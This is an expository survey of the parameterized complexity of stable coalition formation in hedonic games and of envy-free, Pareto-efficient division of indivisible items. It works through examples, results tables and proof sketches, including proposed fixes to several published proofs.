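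Peters had claimed faster algorithms, with running times that grow like 2^(td²) for connected groups and 2^(td⁵) for groups in general. Hanaka and Lampis found a gap in the argument. His method records which links near an agent lie within a group and infers the groups from these links. But two of Ann's contacts may be in the same group because a chain of members connects them through a distant part of the network. The method then treats them as members of two separate groups, each worth perhaps 2 to Ann, when joining their actual group would give her 4.

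They also proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), no algorithm for Nash stability runs in time t to the power o(t), times a polynomial in n, even with bounded weights and a bounded number of contacts. Peters's running times would violate this bound. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic released in October 2026 refuted ETH, so the theorem no longer rules out such running times, but the gap in Peters's proof remains. Closing it would also be a major result about 3-SAT. The reduction turns a formula with n variables into a network with treewidth of order n / log n, so an algorithm that takes 2 to the power O(t) steps would solve 3-SAT in 2 to the power O(n / log n), which is faster than the running time that Brunner and colleagues give for OpenAI's algorithm.

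### Groups that leave together

Nash stability is quick to check, but checking core stability is coNP-complete in general and means searching up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets of agents for a blocking coalition. Deciding whether a core-stable division exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and consists of questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …?"

On a tree with symmetric values, checking takes linear time. The method of Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis picks a root and works upwards from the leaves. For each agent, it computes the most the agent could get from a breakaway group within its own branch in which every other member gains. A neighbour below joins if the link is not negative and the neighbour would be better off. In the chain with the division {a, b} and {c, d}, let d be the root. Agent a already gets 3 from being with b, so it would not gain by joining b in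 a new group. Agent b would gain by joining c, because it would get 4 instead of 3. Agent c would also get 4 instead of 3, so {b, c} is a blocking coalition.

Adding one more hub to a star makes the check coNP-complete if the weights can be large. The proof is a reduction from Partition. Suppose the hubs are x and y, and the numbers to be split are 3, 5 and 8, which total 16, with one agent for each number. In the given division, x gets 24 from a partner and y gets 8 from another, while the three number agents are alone. x and y value each other at slightly more than 16. Each number agent's link to x is worth slightly more than its number, and its link to y is worth exactly minus its number, so it gains a little if both hubs are present.

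If x and y break away together, x needs number agents whose values total at least 8, and y accepts a total of at most 8. The sets {8} and {3, 5} both meet these conditions, so the division is not core-stable. If the last number is 10 instead of 8 and the other values change accordingly, the target is 9. No subset of the numbers adds up to 9, so the division is core-stable.

Small weights help, but several restrictions that make other problems easy still fail here. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis obtain the following results for checking a given division with symmetric values:

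| What is small | Weights | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover number | Polynomial in the input size | XP |
| Vertex integrity | Polynomial in the input size | co-W[1]-hard |
| Vertex integrity and largest weight | Any whole numbers up to that limit | FPT |
| Treedepth | 1 and −1 | co-W[1]-hard |
| Treewidth | Polynomial in the input size | XP |
| Treewidth and number of contacts | Any, written in binary | FPT |

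In the last case, the running time is 2^O(td). An agent with four contacts has at most 16 possible values for a breakaway group, however large the weights are. For each agent in a bag, the program records either that the agent stays behind or which of these values it has so far. A bag of four such agents needs at most 17⁴ = 83,521 records, so checking is feasible in networks where finding a stable division is not.

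Deciding whether a core-stable division exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when every link includes at least one of the same twelve agents, if the weights can be large. The hardness proof attaches copies of the six-agent game to other agents. Each copy is unstable unless one of its members joins someone outside it, so the attached copies restrict which divisions can be stable.

Peters used logic to show that the problem is FPT when parameterised by the treewidth t and the maximum number of contacts per agent d. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis give an explicit algorithm, but its running time is 2^(2^O(td)). For each partial division, the algorithm has to record which partial breakaway groups are still a threat. If ten agents matter at some point, they form 1,024 possible sets, and any combination of these sets may be a threat, so there could be 2¹⁰²⁴ different records. Assuming ETH, they also prove that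 no algorithm can avoid the second exponential in the treewidth, even when the number of contacts is bounded.

Another restriction is to consider only small breakaway groups, since large ones are difficult to organise. A thousand agents can form about 167 million groups of at most three, which a program can check in seconds. But the check is co-W[1]-hard in the size limit, so it soon becomes infeasible as the limit grows. Finding a division that no group of three or fewer would leave is NP-complete, even with bounded weights and few contacts per agent.

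### Friends, enemies and neutrals

Large weights cause some of this hardness, but removing them does not make stability problems easy. *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (Chen, Csáji and colleagues, 2022) studies agents who do not assign numerical values to each other. Each agent regards every other agent as a friend or an enemy, prefers groups with more friends, and breaks ties in favour of fewer enemies. Friendship need not be mutual.

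A core-stable division always exists in this model and can be found in linear time. In a graph with an arrow from each agent to each of its friends, two agents belong to the same group if each can reach the other by following arrows. To see why nobody can break away, suppose a set S of agents leaves. Among the original groups with members in S, at least one has no arrows to the others. Its members in S have no friends in S outside their old group. If they left anyone behind, at least one of them has lost a friend. If the whole group left, they have the same friends as before and at least as many enemies.

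Checking whether some other division is core-stable is coNP-complete, although it had been conjectured to be easy. Chen and colleagues prove this even when the friendship network is planar and no agent has more than four links. They suggest that the hardness could discourage manipulation, because agents must solve this problem to know whether leaving would benefit them. That protection is weak, since a worst-case result is little evidence of how hard the problem is for a particular set of agents in their own group.

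Small existing groups make the check easier. The procedure first looks for a breakaway group in which everyone gains friends. It repeatedly deletes any agent who would not have more friends among those remaining than in their present group, and any agents left at the end form such a group. If none are left, every blocking coalition has a member who gains no friends and so must have fewer enemies. Everyone is either a friend or an enemy, so the coalition is no larger than that member's present group. If no present group has more than κ members, the procedure needs to check only sets of at most κ agents. This gives an XP algorithm in κ, and the problem is co-W[1]-hard in κ. It becomes FPT if the parameter also includes the number of friendship links per agent, or the number of arrows one must delete to remove all cycles.

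If agents can also be neutral towards each other, the size argument fails, because a breakaway group can include any number of neutral agents. Checking core stability is then coNP-complete even when the group sizes, the number of friends and enemies per agent, and the number of arrows to delete are all bounded by constants. Deciding whether a Nash-stable division exists is NP-complete even when the number of friends and enemies per agent and the number of arrows to delete are constants. Limiting the number of friends and enemies per agent is therefore not enough by itself for tractability, and neither is limiting treewidth.

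### Divisions that would win a vote

Stability can also be defined by majority vote. A division is strongly popular if it would beat every other division in a vote where indifferent agents abstain. At most one such division can exist, since two could not beat each other. *Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) shows that, with additive preferences, deciding whether one exists is complete for PCW, a recently defined class that contains both NP and coNP and lies within Σ₂ᵖ. Deciding whether some division would never lose a vote, which is a weaker condition, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

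If no agent has a negative value for another, the strong version is easy for any network. No agent prefers another division to a single group of everyone, so no other division can beat that group in a vote, and only it can be strongly popular. Gilboa proves that it is strongly popular exactly when the links with positive values connect all the agents. For instance, if two departments have no such links between them, everyone is indifferent between one joint group and two separate ones, so the vote is a tie. For networks with negative values, Peters's theorem does not settle the question, because his logic can express comparisons between an agent's preferences but cannot count votes.

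## A fixed number of groups that nobody would leave to be alone

An organiser who cannot guarantee a stable division might ask only that it be individually rational, meaning that no agent would rather be alone. If the number of groups is not fixed, leaving everyone alone trivially satisfies this, even under a cap on group size. An organiser who must seat a hundred guests at ten tables cannot leave everyone alone.

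In *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games*, Fioravantes, Gahlawat, Melissinos and Schierreich ask whether agents with additive preferences can form exactly k non-empty groups that are individually rational. A second version also sets a minimum and a maximum size for each group. The results also apply to agents who care about the average value of their companions instead of the sum, because dividing the sum by the group's size does not change its sign.

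### Enough groups to keep people apart

If groups can have any size, the problem is hard only when k, the number of groups, is small. One can colour a network of treewidth t with t + 1 colours so that linked agents have different colours. If the agents of each colour form a group, every agent is indifferent to its companions and no worse off than alone. Splitting a group keeps this true, so an acceptable division exists for every k from t + 1 up to the number of agents.

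Such a division separates friends as well as enemies, so the organiser may not like it. But it shows that individual rationality is a weak requirement when there are many groups.

### Managers who need compensation

With two groups, the problem is NP-complete even when the vertex cover number is 4. The proof is a reduction from Partition. Given the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 5, for example, which add up to 14, the reduction creates an employee for each number and four managers, p, p′, q and q′. An employee and a manager value each other at the employee's number. The managers p and p′ value each other at −7, as do q and q′, and any other two managers value each other at −21.

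Manager p cannot share a group with q or q′, because all the employees together are worth only 14. So p and p′ must be in one group and q and q′ in the other, and each pair needs employees worth at least 7. The division is acceptable only if the numbers split into two sets with equal sums, such as {2, 5} and {3, 4}. Adding employees leaves the vertex cover number at 4, so the hardness comes from large numbers.

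If all values are small whole numbers, a table of reachable totals works, as it does for Partition. For each way of dividing the managers, the program adds the employees one at a time and records which combinations of totals the managers can have. Suppose there are two teams, three managers and 97 employees, with all values between −2 and 2. Each manager's total has at most 397 possible values, so the table has about 63 million entries, and the calculation takes less than a minute at a billion steps a second. With ten managers and 90 employees, the table would have about 10²⁶ entries.

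This algorithm is XP in the vertex cover number, and there is probably no FPT algorithm. Replacing the two pairs of managers with k pairs turns the construction above into bin packing with k bins, which is W[1]-hard in k even when the numbers are small. Fioravantes and colleagues also prove a sharper lower bound on the exponent, but their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which algorithms released by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 refuted.

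### Programs made of blocks

The problem becomes FPT if the parameter includes both the vertex cover number and the largest value. Fioravantes and colleagues prove this with an N-fold integer program. Another way is to treat employees with the same values as one type and apply Lenstra's algorithm, but three managers and symmetric values from −2 to 2 allow 125 types, so two teams would require 250 unknowns, far too many for that algorithm.

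The unknowns of an N-fold program fall into blocks. Each block has a few constraints of its own, and a few shared constraints link all the blocks. In this program, each employee is a block. Suppose managers p and q lead the first team, r leads the second, and p and q value each other at −2. Employee x has two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, which record whether x joins the first or the second team. The block's own constraint is x₁ + x₂ = 1. If x would rather be alone than join one of the teams, the program leaves out the unknown for that team. This preference depends only on the team's managers, because employees have no links to one another.

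The shared constraints ensure that no manager's total is negative and no team is empty. For example, if p values x at 2 and employee y at 1, p's constraint begins 2x₁ + y₁ and requires a total of at least 2. Three managers and two teams give five shared constraints, however many employees there are. The program has too many unknowns for Lenstra's theorem and too many constraints for the theorems that require few of them, but only a few constraints connect one employee to another.

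An algorithm can start with any assignment that satisfies the blocks' own constraints and look for changes that reduce the managers' total shortfall. Large changes break up into small ones. Moving one employee changes each manager's total by at most the largest value, and Steinitz's lemma gives an order of the moves in which the running totals stay within a small region. If there are many moves, some running total must occur twice. The moves between the two occurrences cancel out in the shared constraints, so they form a smaller change that the algorithm can make separately. Each constraint's surplus or shortfall counts as an extra unknown in this argument. To find the best small change, the algorithm goes through the blocks one by one and keeps a table of running totals, which only has to cover the small region.

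In *Faster Algorithms for Integer Programs with Block Structure*, Eisenbrand, Hunkenschröder and Klein (2018) proved a better bound on the size of the changes that cannot be broken up further. Their running time is exponential only in the numbers of shared constraints and of each block's own constraints, with the largest coefficient in the base, and grows roughly with the square of the number of blocks. *A Fixed-Parameter Algorithm for 4-Block Integer Programming* (2026) notes that unrelated large coefficients in the shared constraints would encode Subset Sum. The hardness proof with four managers uses much the same encoding, so the largest value has to be part of the parameter.

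For the team of a hundred, the simple table is probably the better method. With five shared constraints and values up to 2, the argument above only guarantees that changes with more than about four million moves can be split into smaller ones. The N-fold program is useful for proving that the exponent does not grow with the number of managers.

When groups have size limits, Fioravantes and colleagues also need the number of groups as a parameter. If there are more groups than managers and each group has its own limits, their program does not determine which groups should have managers.

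### Two groups in a tree-like network

Small treedepth is not enough for an FPT algorithm, even with two groups and when every value is −1, 0 or 1. The proof starts from General Factors, which was also used to prove the hardness result for capped teams. In that problem, each vertex has a list of allowed degrees, and the task is to delete edges so that every vertex ends up with a degree on its list.

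With only two groups, an agent who has enemies and no friends forces all those enemies into the other group. The proof uses such agents to keep each vertex's two "counters" in the same group. If α is the number chosen from the vertex's list, the first counter starts with a total of α and loses 1 for every edge that remains at the vertex. The second starts with −α and gains 1 for every such edge. The first total is nonnegative only if at most α edges remain, and the second only if at least α do, so exactly α must remain.

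When values are −1, 0 or 1, a dynamic program over a tree decomposition gives an XP algorithm in the treewidth. It records the groups of the agents in the current bag and each agent's total so far. These totals can be large if an agent has many contacts, and limiting the number of contacts makes the problem FPT. When groups have size limits, the program must also record the size of each group, and it can no longer rely on the fact that enough colours always give an acceptable division. Fioravantes and colleagues leave open whether there is an XP algorithm for treewidth alone with size limits.

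They also state that the problem is NP-complete when every two agents have a nonzero value for each other, even with two groups and small values. Their proof fails if groups can be any size. It reduces from the problem of finding a clique of t vertices in a graph with η vertices, where η is greater than t, by creating an agent for each vertex and four more agents, a, b, c and d. The vertex agents grouped with a and b are supposed to form the clique. But a and b value each other at 2t², so they can form a group by themselves. The others can form the second group. In it, c and d value each other at t − η but value the vertex agents at η in total, and the vertex agents value everyone in the group positively. This division is acceptable whether or not the graph has such a clique.

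If the groups must have t + 2 and η − t + 2 members, this division is impossible and the original proof works. For groups of any size, the proof needs a small addition. Two new agents, e and f, value each other at −3. Each values a, b and every vertex agent at 1, and c and d at −2η. They have to join a and b, and they will accept each other only if at least one vertex agent joins them. To compensate for the new values, a's value for each vertex agent falls from −2t to −2t − 2, and its value for b rises to 2t² + 2t. The two groups are then acceptable exactly when t vertex agents that form a clique are grouped with a, b, e and f.

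### Enemies first or friends first

Schierreich and Schlotter (August 2026) study a simpler kind of preference in a paper with the same title and the subtitle *Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*. Under the friend-first rule, which is the one in Chen and colleagues' model with neutral agents, agents prefer groups with more friends and break ties in favour of fewer enemies. Under the enemy-first rule, they prefer groups with fewer enemies and break ties in favour of more friends.

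An agent who is alone has no friends or enemies in its group, so under the enemy-first rule, a group is acceptable to an agent only if it contains no enemy. Under the friend-first rule, a group is acceptable if it contains a friend or no enemy. Suppose a and b are friends, c and d are friends, and a and c are enemies. A group of all four is acceptable under the friend-first rule, because each agent has a friend in it, but not under the enemy-first rule, because a and c would both rather be alone.

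The enemy-first problem is graph colouring with limits on how often each colour appears. Friendships do not affect it. It is NP-complete for three groups, even if every agent has exactly four enemies. It is easy for two groups, because each connected part of the enmity network splits in only one way. For example, if three parts split 3–1, 2–2 and 4–1, the first group can have 4, 6, 7 or 9 of the 13 agents. The agents can therefore form groups of 6 and 7, but not 5 and 8.

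Under the friend-first rule, any division is acceptable if nobody has enemies. The rule can be expressed with additive preferences in which each friend is worth n and each enemy is worth −1, where n is the number of agents. But the largest value is then n, so the N-fold method gives only an XP algorithm.

### Mutual and one-sided relations

Schierreich and Schlotter find that the friend-first problem is often easier when all friendships and enmities are mutual. The table shows some of their results for k groups, either of any size or of equal size (differing by at most one). A recluse is an agent with enemies but no friends.

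| Restriction | Any size, mutual | Any size, one-sided | Equal size, mutual | Equal size, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recluses | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most one enemy per agent | Polynomial | NP-hard | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| One agent is part of every enmity | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Two agents cover every enmity | Polynomial | NP-hard | Open | NP-hard |
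| Three agents cover every enmity | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Four agents cover every enmity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Small treewidth | FPT | FPT | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |

If relations are mutual and there are no recluses, an acceptable division into k groups always exists. One can start with the groups of agents connected by friendships. If there are too many groups, some can safely be merged, because everyone with an enemy already has a friend in their group. If there are too few, one can take a tree of friendships that connects all the members of a group and move a leaf of that tree into a new group. Everyone left behind still has a friend or is now alone.

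This fails when friendship can be one-sided. Suppose a hundred agents form a ring in which each likes only the next and regards all the others as enemies. If any two share a group, at least one has an enemy there and needs the next agent to join. That agent then needs the one after, and so on until the whole ring is in the group. The agents in the ring must therefore all be in the same group or all be in different groups, and the NP-hardness proof uses many such rings.

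The row with one agent in every enmity shows that requiring equal group sizes can make the problem harder. If groups can have any size and k is at least 2, the organiser can leave that agent alone and divide the others freely. With two groups of equal size, that agent's group must contain half of all the agents. The others in the group may all dislike that agent, and each one who does needs a friend there. When friendships are one-sided, choosing the members of that group is NP-hard.

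For groups of any size, small treewidth helps more here than it does with additive values. One friend outweighs any number of enemies, so the dynamic program need only record whether each bag agent's group so far contains a friend, only enemies, or neither. With treewidth 5 and three groups, a bag needs at most about 4.3 million records, however many contacts the agents have. If 300 agents must form three equal groups, the program must also count each group's members, which raises the limit to about 5.4 billion records. The exponent of the number of agents grows with the number of groups, k, and the problem is W[1]-hard even when parameterised by both treewidth and k.

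For groups of prescribed sizes, Schierreich and Schlotter give an FPT algorithm parameterised by the vertex cover number of the network of all relations. It tries every way of dividing the agents in the cover and deciding which of them will have a friend in their group, then assigns everyone else with a network-flow calculation. This calculation ensures that the agents in the cover accept their groups, but does not check whether the others do. Suppose c and f are friends, c and four other agents are enemies, and the six must form two groups of three. No division is acceptable, because if c is with f, the third member has an enemy and no friend, and otherwise c has two enemies and no friend. But the published algorithm answers yes, because it puts c with f and one of the enemies. The repair is to let an agent outside the cover join a group only if the cover agents there include a friend of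 that agent or none of them is its enemy. This is easy to check because agents outside the cover have no relations with one another.

### The cases left open

As of late November 2026, no paper seems to have settled the open entries in Schierreich and Schlotter's results, but short arguments settle several of them.

One entry covers games with mutual relations, groups of any size and exactly one recluse. If the number of groups, k, is at least two, the organiser can leave the recluse alone and divide the other agents into k − 1 groups using the method for games without recluses. The other agents keep all their friends, because the recluse is nobody's friend. If k = 1, everyone must be in the same group, which is unacceptable because it puts the recluse with an enemy.

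The case in which relations are mutual and nobody has more than two enemies is NP-complete, even with two groups. The reduction starts from formulas whose clauses list three variables each, where every clause must contain at least one true variable and one false one:

1. Create an agent without enemies for each variable.
2. For each clause, create two trios, u, v, w and u′, v′, w′. The members of each trio are enemies of one another, and w and w′ have no friends.
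3. Make both u and u′ friends with the clause's three variable agents.
4. Give v a single friend p, and v′ a single friend p′. Add two agents without friends, z and z′, and make p and z, z and z′, and z′ and p′ enemies.

Since w has no friends, its enemies u and v must both be in the other group. They are enemies of each other, so each needs a friend there, and v must be with p. Similarly, v′ must be with p′. The agents z and z′ must also avoid their enemies, so the chain p, z, z′, p′ alternates between the groups, which puts p and p′ in different groups. So u and u′ are in different groups too, and each needs one of the clause's variable agents in its group. One group represents true and the other false, so every clause has at least one true variable and one false variable. Conversely, any assignment with this property gives an acceptable division.

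The proof also covers groups of equal size, because each clause adds five agents to each group, and one extra neutral agent per variable can balance the rest. With three or more groups of any size, the problem is easy again, because three colours are enough to separate enemies when no agent has more than two enemies.

The case of equal groups in the table, where two agents cover every mutual enmity, remains open. So does the case of mutual relations and at most one enemy per agent when the prescribed group sizes differ. The open question that most interests Schierreich and Schlotter is whether the problem is FPT in the vertex cover number when each group has its own minimum and maximum size. Size ranges caused the same difficulty for additive preferences when there were more groups than agents in the cover.

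### Groups with enough links

An organiser may care more about how well each group works as a whole than about its individual members. In *Parameterized Complexity of Edge-Constrained Graph Partitioning*, Gaikwad, Pokorný and Valla (2026) study how to divide a network into r groups that each contain at least γ links. For example, a club may want several football teams whose players cooperate well. A team can have the required γ links even if one of its players has no links to the others.

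If γ = 1, the organiser needs r links that share no agents, which is a matching problem. If γ = 2, the problem is NP-hard, because it includes the problem of dividing a network into connected groups of three.

When the number of groups, r, and the minimum number of links in each group, γ, are both small, Gaikwad and colleagues can shrink the network to a kernel with on the order of rγ² agents. If the network has rγ links that share no agents, the answer is yes, because each group can have γ of them. Otherwise, any maximal set of such links has fewer than rγ links, so their endpoints form a vertex cover with fewer than 2rγ agents. Further rules limit the number of agents outside the cover. For four groups with at least five links each, fewer than 240 agents remain.

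They also use an N-fold program to show that the problem is FPT in the vertex integrity, which is small if removing a few agents leaves only small pieces. Here, most of the blocks represent groups instead of agents. Each has a constraint requiring enough links, and the shared constraints ensure that the groups use exactly the pieces available. The number of groups can therefore be large. A small number of groups does not by itself make the problem easy, since the problem is W[1]-hard in r even when the network is just a set of separate paths.

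Negative links make the problem much harder. If each group's positive links must outnumber its negative ones by at least γ, the problem is NP-hard even when r + γ = 3 and the network is two separate cliques. For positive links, Gaikwad and colleagues leave open whether the problem is FPT when parameterised by treewidth plus γ.

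## Sharing out indivisible items

Agents in a coalitional resource game (CRG) pool what they own to achieve goals. Heirs, or partners closing a firm, instead divide a common set of items, and each wants a share. The items are indivisible, so an heir gets all of a painting or none of it.

An agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items in it. A division is envy-free if no agent values another agent's bundle more than its own. Giving nobody anything would be envy-free, so the basic problem requires the agents to share out every item.

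The problem is NP-hard even for two agents who agree on each item's value. Suppose two heirs both value five items at 12, 9, 7, 6 and 2, a total of 36. If one gets more than 18, the other is envious, so each must get exactly 18. Here that is possible, because 12 + 6 = 9 + 7 + 2, but deciding in general whether an equal split exists is the Partition problem.

### Many copies of a few kinds

Two items are of the same kind if every agent values them equally, like two shares in the same company. With n agents and m kinds, let x(i, j) be the number of copies of kind j that agent i gets, and let u(i, j) be agent i's value for one copy. An integer linear program (ILP) describes the envy-free divisions:

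- For each kind j, the sum of x(i, j) over all agents is the number of copies available.
- For every two agents i and k, the sum of u(i, j) · x(i, j) over all kinds is at least the sum of u(i, j) · x(k, j).
- Each x(i, j) is a non-negative whole number.

The program has nm unknowns, so by Lenstra's theorem the problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the number of agents plus the number of kinds. Three agents and four kinds give 12 unknowns, regardless of the number of copies of each kind. The number of ways to share the items grows from about 19 million with ten copies of each kind to about 6 × 10³⁰ with ten thousand.

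### When an envy-free division is wasteful

A division is Pareto-efficient if no other division is better for some agent and worse for none. *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Made More Practical* (Bredereck, Figiel and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of three siblings who inherit their uncle's belongings. The table shows what one copy of each item is worth to each sibling.

| Item | Copies | Alice | Bob | Carol |
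|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | 4 | 2 | −1 | 6 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| Trophy | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Medal | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Painting | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose Alice gets five medals and the painting, Bob gets the trophies and five medals, and Carol gets everything else. Nobody is envious, so the program could return this division. But if Alice swaps the painting for one of Bob's medals, Bob gains 1 and nobody loses.

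After the swap, the division is efficient. If we multiply Alice's values by 10, Bob's by 5 and Carol's by 4, every item is with someone whose weighted value for it is highest, so no other division has a higher weighted total. A division that was better for some and worse for none would have a higher total, so there is no such division. Some efficient divisions have no weights that work in this way. Suppose one agent values a ring at 4 and a watch at 3, and another values them at 5 and 3. Giving the ring to the first agent and the watch to the second is efficient, but no weights make each item's weighted value highest for the agent who receives it.

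Another ILP can check whether a given division is efficient by searching for a better one. Finding an efficient envy-free division is harder, because the program must find an envy-free division x such that, for every division y, y does not improve on x. Lenstra's theorem covers "there is an x" but not the "for every y" that follows. With additive values, deciding whether such a division exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. Bouveret and Lang (2008) began the systematic study of this problem's complexity in *Efficiency and Envy-freeness in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, and proved that the problem is NP-hard even if every value is 0 or 1.

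### Few agents, few items or few utility levels

*Complexity of Efficient and Envy-Free Resource Allocation* (Bliem, Bredereck and Niedermeier, 2016) studies three parameters: the number of agents, the number of items and the number of different values.

The problem is FPT in the number of items. The proof is short if no values are negative. In an efficient division, every item that somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it, so an agent who wants something but gets nothing envies whoever has it. With eight items, the answer is therefore no if more than eight agents want anything. Otherwise, an algorithm can ignore the agents who want nothing and try every division among the rest, which is at most 8⁸, or about 17 million.

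The problem is NP-hard even when every value is 0 or 1, so having few different values does not make it tractable by itself. Bliem and colleagues proved that it is also W[1]-hard in the number of agents, even when all agents have the same values and the numbers are small. They used a reduction from bin packing, in which each object to be packed becomes an item worth its size, and items worth 1 fill the remaining space. With k agents and k bins, a division is envy-free exactly when each agent's bundle is worth the capacity of one bin. Such a division is also efficient, because every division of all the items has the same total value.

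A table of reachable totals solves this case in about nTᵏ⁻¹ steps, where n is the number of items and T is the capacity. With a hundred items and T = 1000, this takes a tenth of a second for three agents but more than a day for five. Bringmann, Dürr and Węgrzycki (2026) proved in *Tight (S)ETH-based Lower Bounds for Pseudopolynomial Algorithms for Bin Packing* that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can run in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ · Tᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾ time, and a similar bound holds for efficient envy-free division. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on that hypothesis, so an FPT algorithm is unlikely even without assuming it.

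If there are few agents and few different values, there are also few kinds of item. Three agents and three values, for example, allow at most 27 kinds. Bliem and colleagues report an FPT algorithm for this combination in their abstract, but later work describes the version with Pareto-efficiency as a question they left open.

### Blocking every improving trade

Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk, Knop and Niedermeier answered much of that question in *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation* (2019). They proved that the problem is FPT in the number of agents plus the largest absolute value, even with many copies of each item. It is also FPT in the number of agents plus the number of kinds of item if the values and numbers of copies are small.

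Their method uses the theory behind N-fold programs, which shows that if any trade improves a division, a small one does. The size of this trade depends only on the parameter, so the method can list all the small improving trades in advance. Because values are additive, a trade that improves one division improves every division in which the agents can carry it out. So for every trade on the list, an efficient division must leave some agent without enough of the items it would have to give up. In the siblings' case, Alice must not have the painting while Bob has a medal. An ILP can express such conditions with extra yes-or-no unknowns.

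The same four researchers removed the need for small numbers of copies in *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Using Parametric Integer Linear Programming* (2023). The agents want an envy-free division that has no improvement, so the researchers test the opposite claim, that every envy-free division has one. This claim has the form "for every z, there is an x", and an algorithm by Eisenbrand and Shmonin can decide such claims efficiently when there are few unknowns. If the claim is false, the algorithm also returns a counterexample, which is a division the agents want.

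The number of copies may now have many digits. The theorem formally requires the largest value to be smaller than any fixed power of the input's length, which would exclude many ordinary inputs. But the proof only needs the number of digits in each value to be that small, so the values can be much larger.

None of these bounds is practical. For two agents, two kinds of item and values up to 2, the 2019 bound allows an ILP with about 2 × 10¹⁵ unknowns. The 2021 implementation finds an envy-free division, uses a second ILP to look for a trade that improves it, and adds a constraint that blocks that trade. It repeats this until it reaches an efficient division or no envy-free division remains, which avoids listing all the trades.

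Bredereck and colleagues tested the program on 1,676 cases from Spliddit, a website that people used to divide real goods. It solved each case within 15 seconds, usually after fewer than ten rounds but occasionally after more than a thousand. An efficient envy-free division existed in 63 per cent of cases. (The 2023 paper mistakenly gives this as the share of cases without one.) Every item in the data came in a single copy, so the test gives little evidence of how the program performs with thousands of copies.

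When no such division exists, the program can search for one that is envy-free up to one item, meaning that any agent's envy of another would disappear if one item were removed from the other's bundle. If no values are negative, an efficient division of this kind always exists.

### Comparing only with neighbours

Employees may know what their own team gets but not what other departments get. *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and Niedermeier, 2018) models this with a network in which each agent compares its bundle only with those of the agents its arrows point to. The paper found that this problem is easier than ordinary envy-freeness in some cases and harder in others.

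If the network has no cycles and no values are negative, sharing out all the items without envy is trivial. At least one agent has no incoming arrows, meaning that no other agent looks at it, and the organiser can give that agent everything. Every agent then sees only others who have received nothing, so nobody is envious, but few people would consider this division fair.

Having few items helps less in a network. Without a network, every agent who wants something must get something. In a network, an agent with nothing may be content because its neighbours have nothing it wants, so hundreds of agents can still matter with only five items. The 2020 version of the paper lists the problem as W[1]-hard in the number of items, even if all values are 0 or 1 and every agent can reach every other by following arrows. With 0/1 values, the problem is FPT in the number of agents, because n agents can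 distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of item. Limiting only the number of neighbours per agent leaves the problem NP-hard.

In *Parameterized Complexity of Envy-Free Resource Allocation in Social Networks* (2023, first presented in 2020), Eiben, Ganian and colleagues add the shape of the network as a parameter. A simple shape alone does not make the problem tractable. Suppose all agents have the same values and the network is a star with arrows in both directions. The centre must not envy any other agent, and no other agent may envy the centre, so all the bundles must have equal value. The problem is then bin packing again, even though the network has treewidth 1 and vertex cover number 1.

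If there are also few kinds of item, a dynamic program over a tree decomposition works. For each bag and each kind of item, it records how many copies each agent in the bag has and how many the finished part of the network has used in total. In a chain of agents with two kinds of item and twenty copies of each, a bag of two agents needs at most about 3.1 million records, however long the chain is. A third kind raises this limit to 5.6 billion.

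The table shows the main results for sharing out all the items. Clique-width can be small even in dense networks, including one where everybody compares themselves with everybody else.

| What is small | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | NP-hard with two agents |
| Number of items | XP, W[1]-hard |
| Number of items and treewidth | FPT |
| Kinds of item, agent types and bundle size | NP-hard when all three are constant |
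| Treewidth and kinds of item | XP, W[1]-hard |
| Clique-width, kinds of item and agent types | XP, W[1]-hard |
| Vertex cover number, kinds of item and bundle size | FPT |
| Number of agents and kinds of item | FPT |

Eiben and colleagues list the last case only as XP and leave open whether it is FPT. It is FPT, because the ILP with nm unknowns still applies when a network only removes the envy constraints between agents who do not compare themselves with each other.

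A small vertex cover could arise if a firm accidentally revealed five employees' benefits to everyone. The other employees don't know one another's benefits, so each compares only with those five. The algorithm tries every combination of small bundles for the five. Each combination determines which bundles each other employee would accept without envy. The algorithm then groups employees who would accept the same bundles and with whom the same members of the five compare themselves, and uses an ILP to find how many in each group should get each bundle.

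Eiben and colleagues also ask whether the problem is FPT in the number of kinds alone when everyone compares with everyone. They note that if all agents have the same values, this amounts to asking whether bin packing is FPT in the number of different sizes. Koana and Kumabe gave an algorithm in 2026 that proves bin packing is, but their result does not cover agents with different values.

### Adding to an existing division

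An organiser often has to share out new items without taking back old ones, which can make envy unavoidable. *The Complexity of Extending Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent values three items at 0.1, 1 and 1, and another values them at 5, 1 and 1. If the first agent already has the first item, the second will envy the first even after getting both of the other items. If the organiser could start afresh, giving the first item to the second agent and the other two to the first would avoid envy.

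Trying every way to hand out k new items among n agents means checking nᵏ allocations, or a billion for three items and a thousand agents. Deligkas and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, even if there are also few kinds of item. The recipients are hard to choose because an agent who would envy one of them may be satisfied after receiving another new item. The problem is FPT when there are few agent types as well as few new items.

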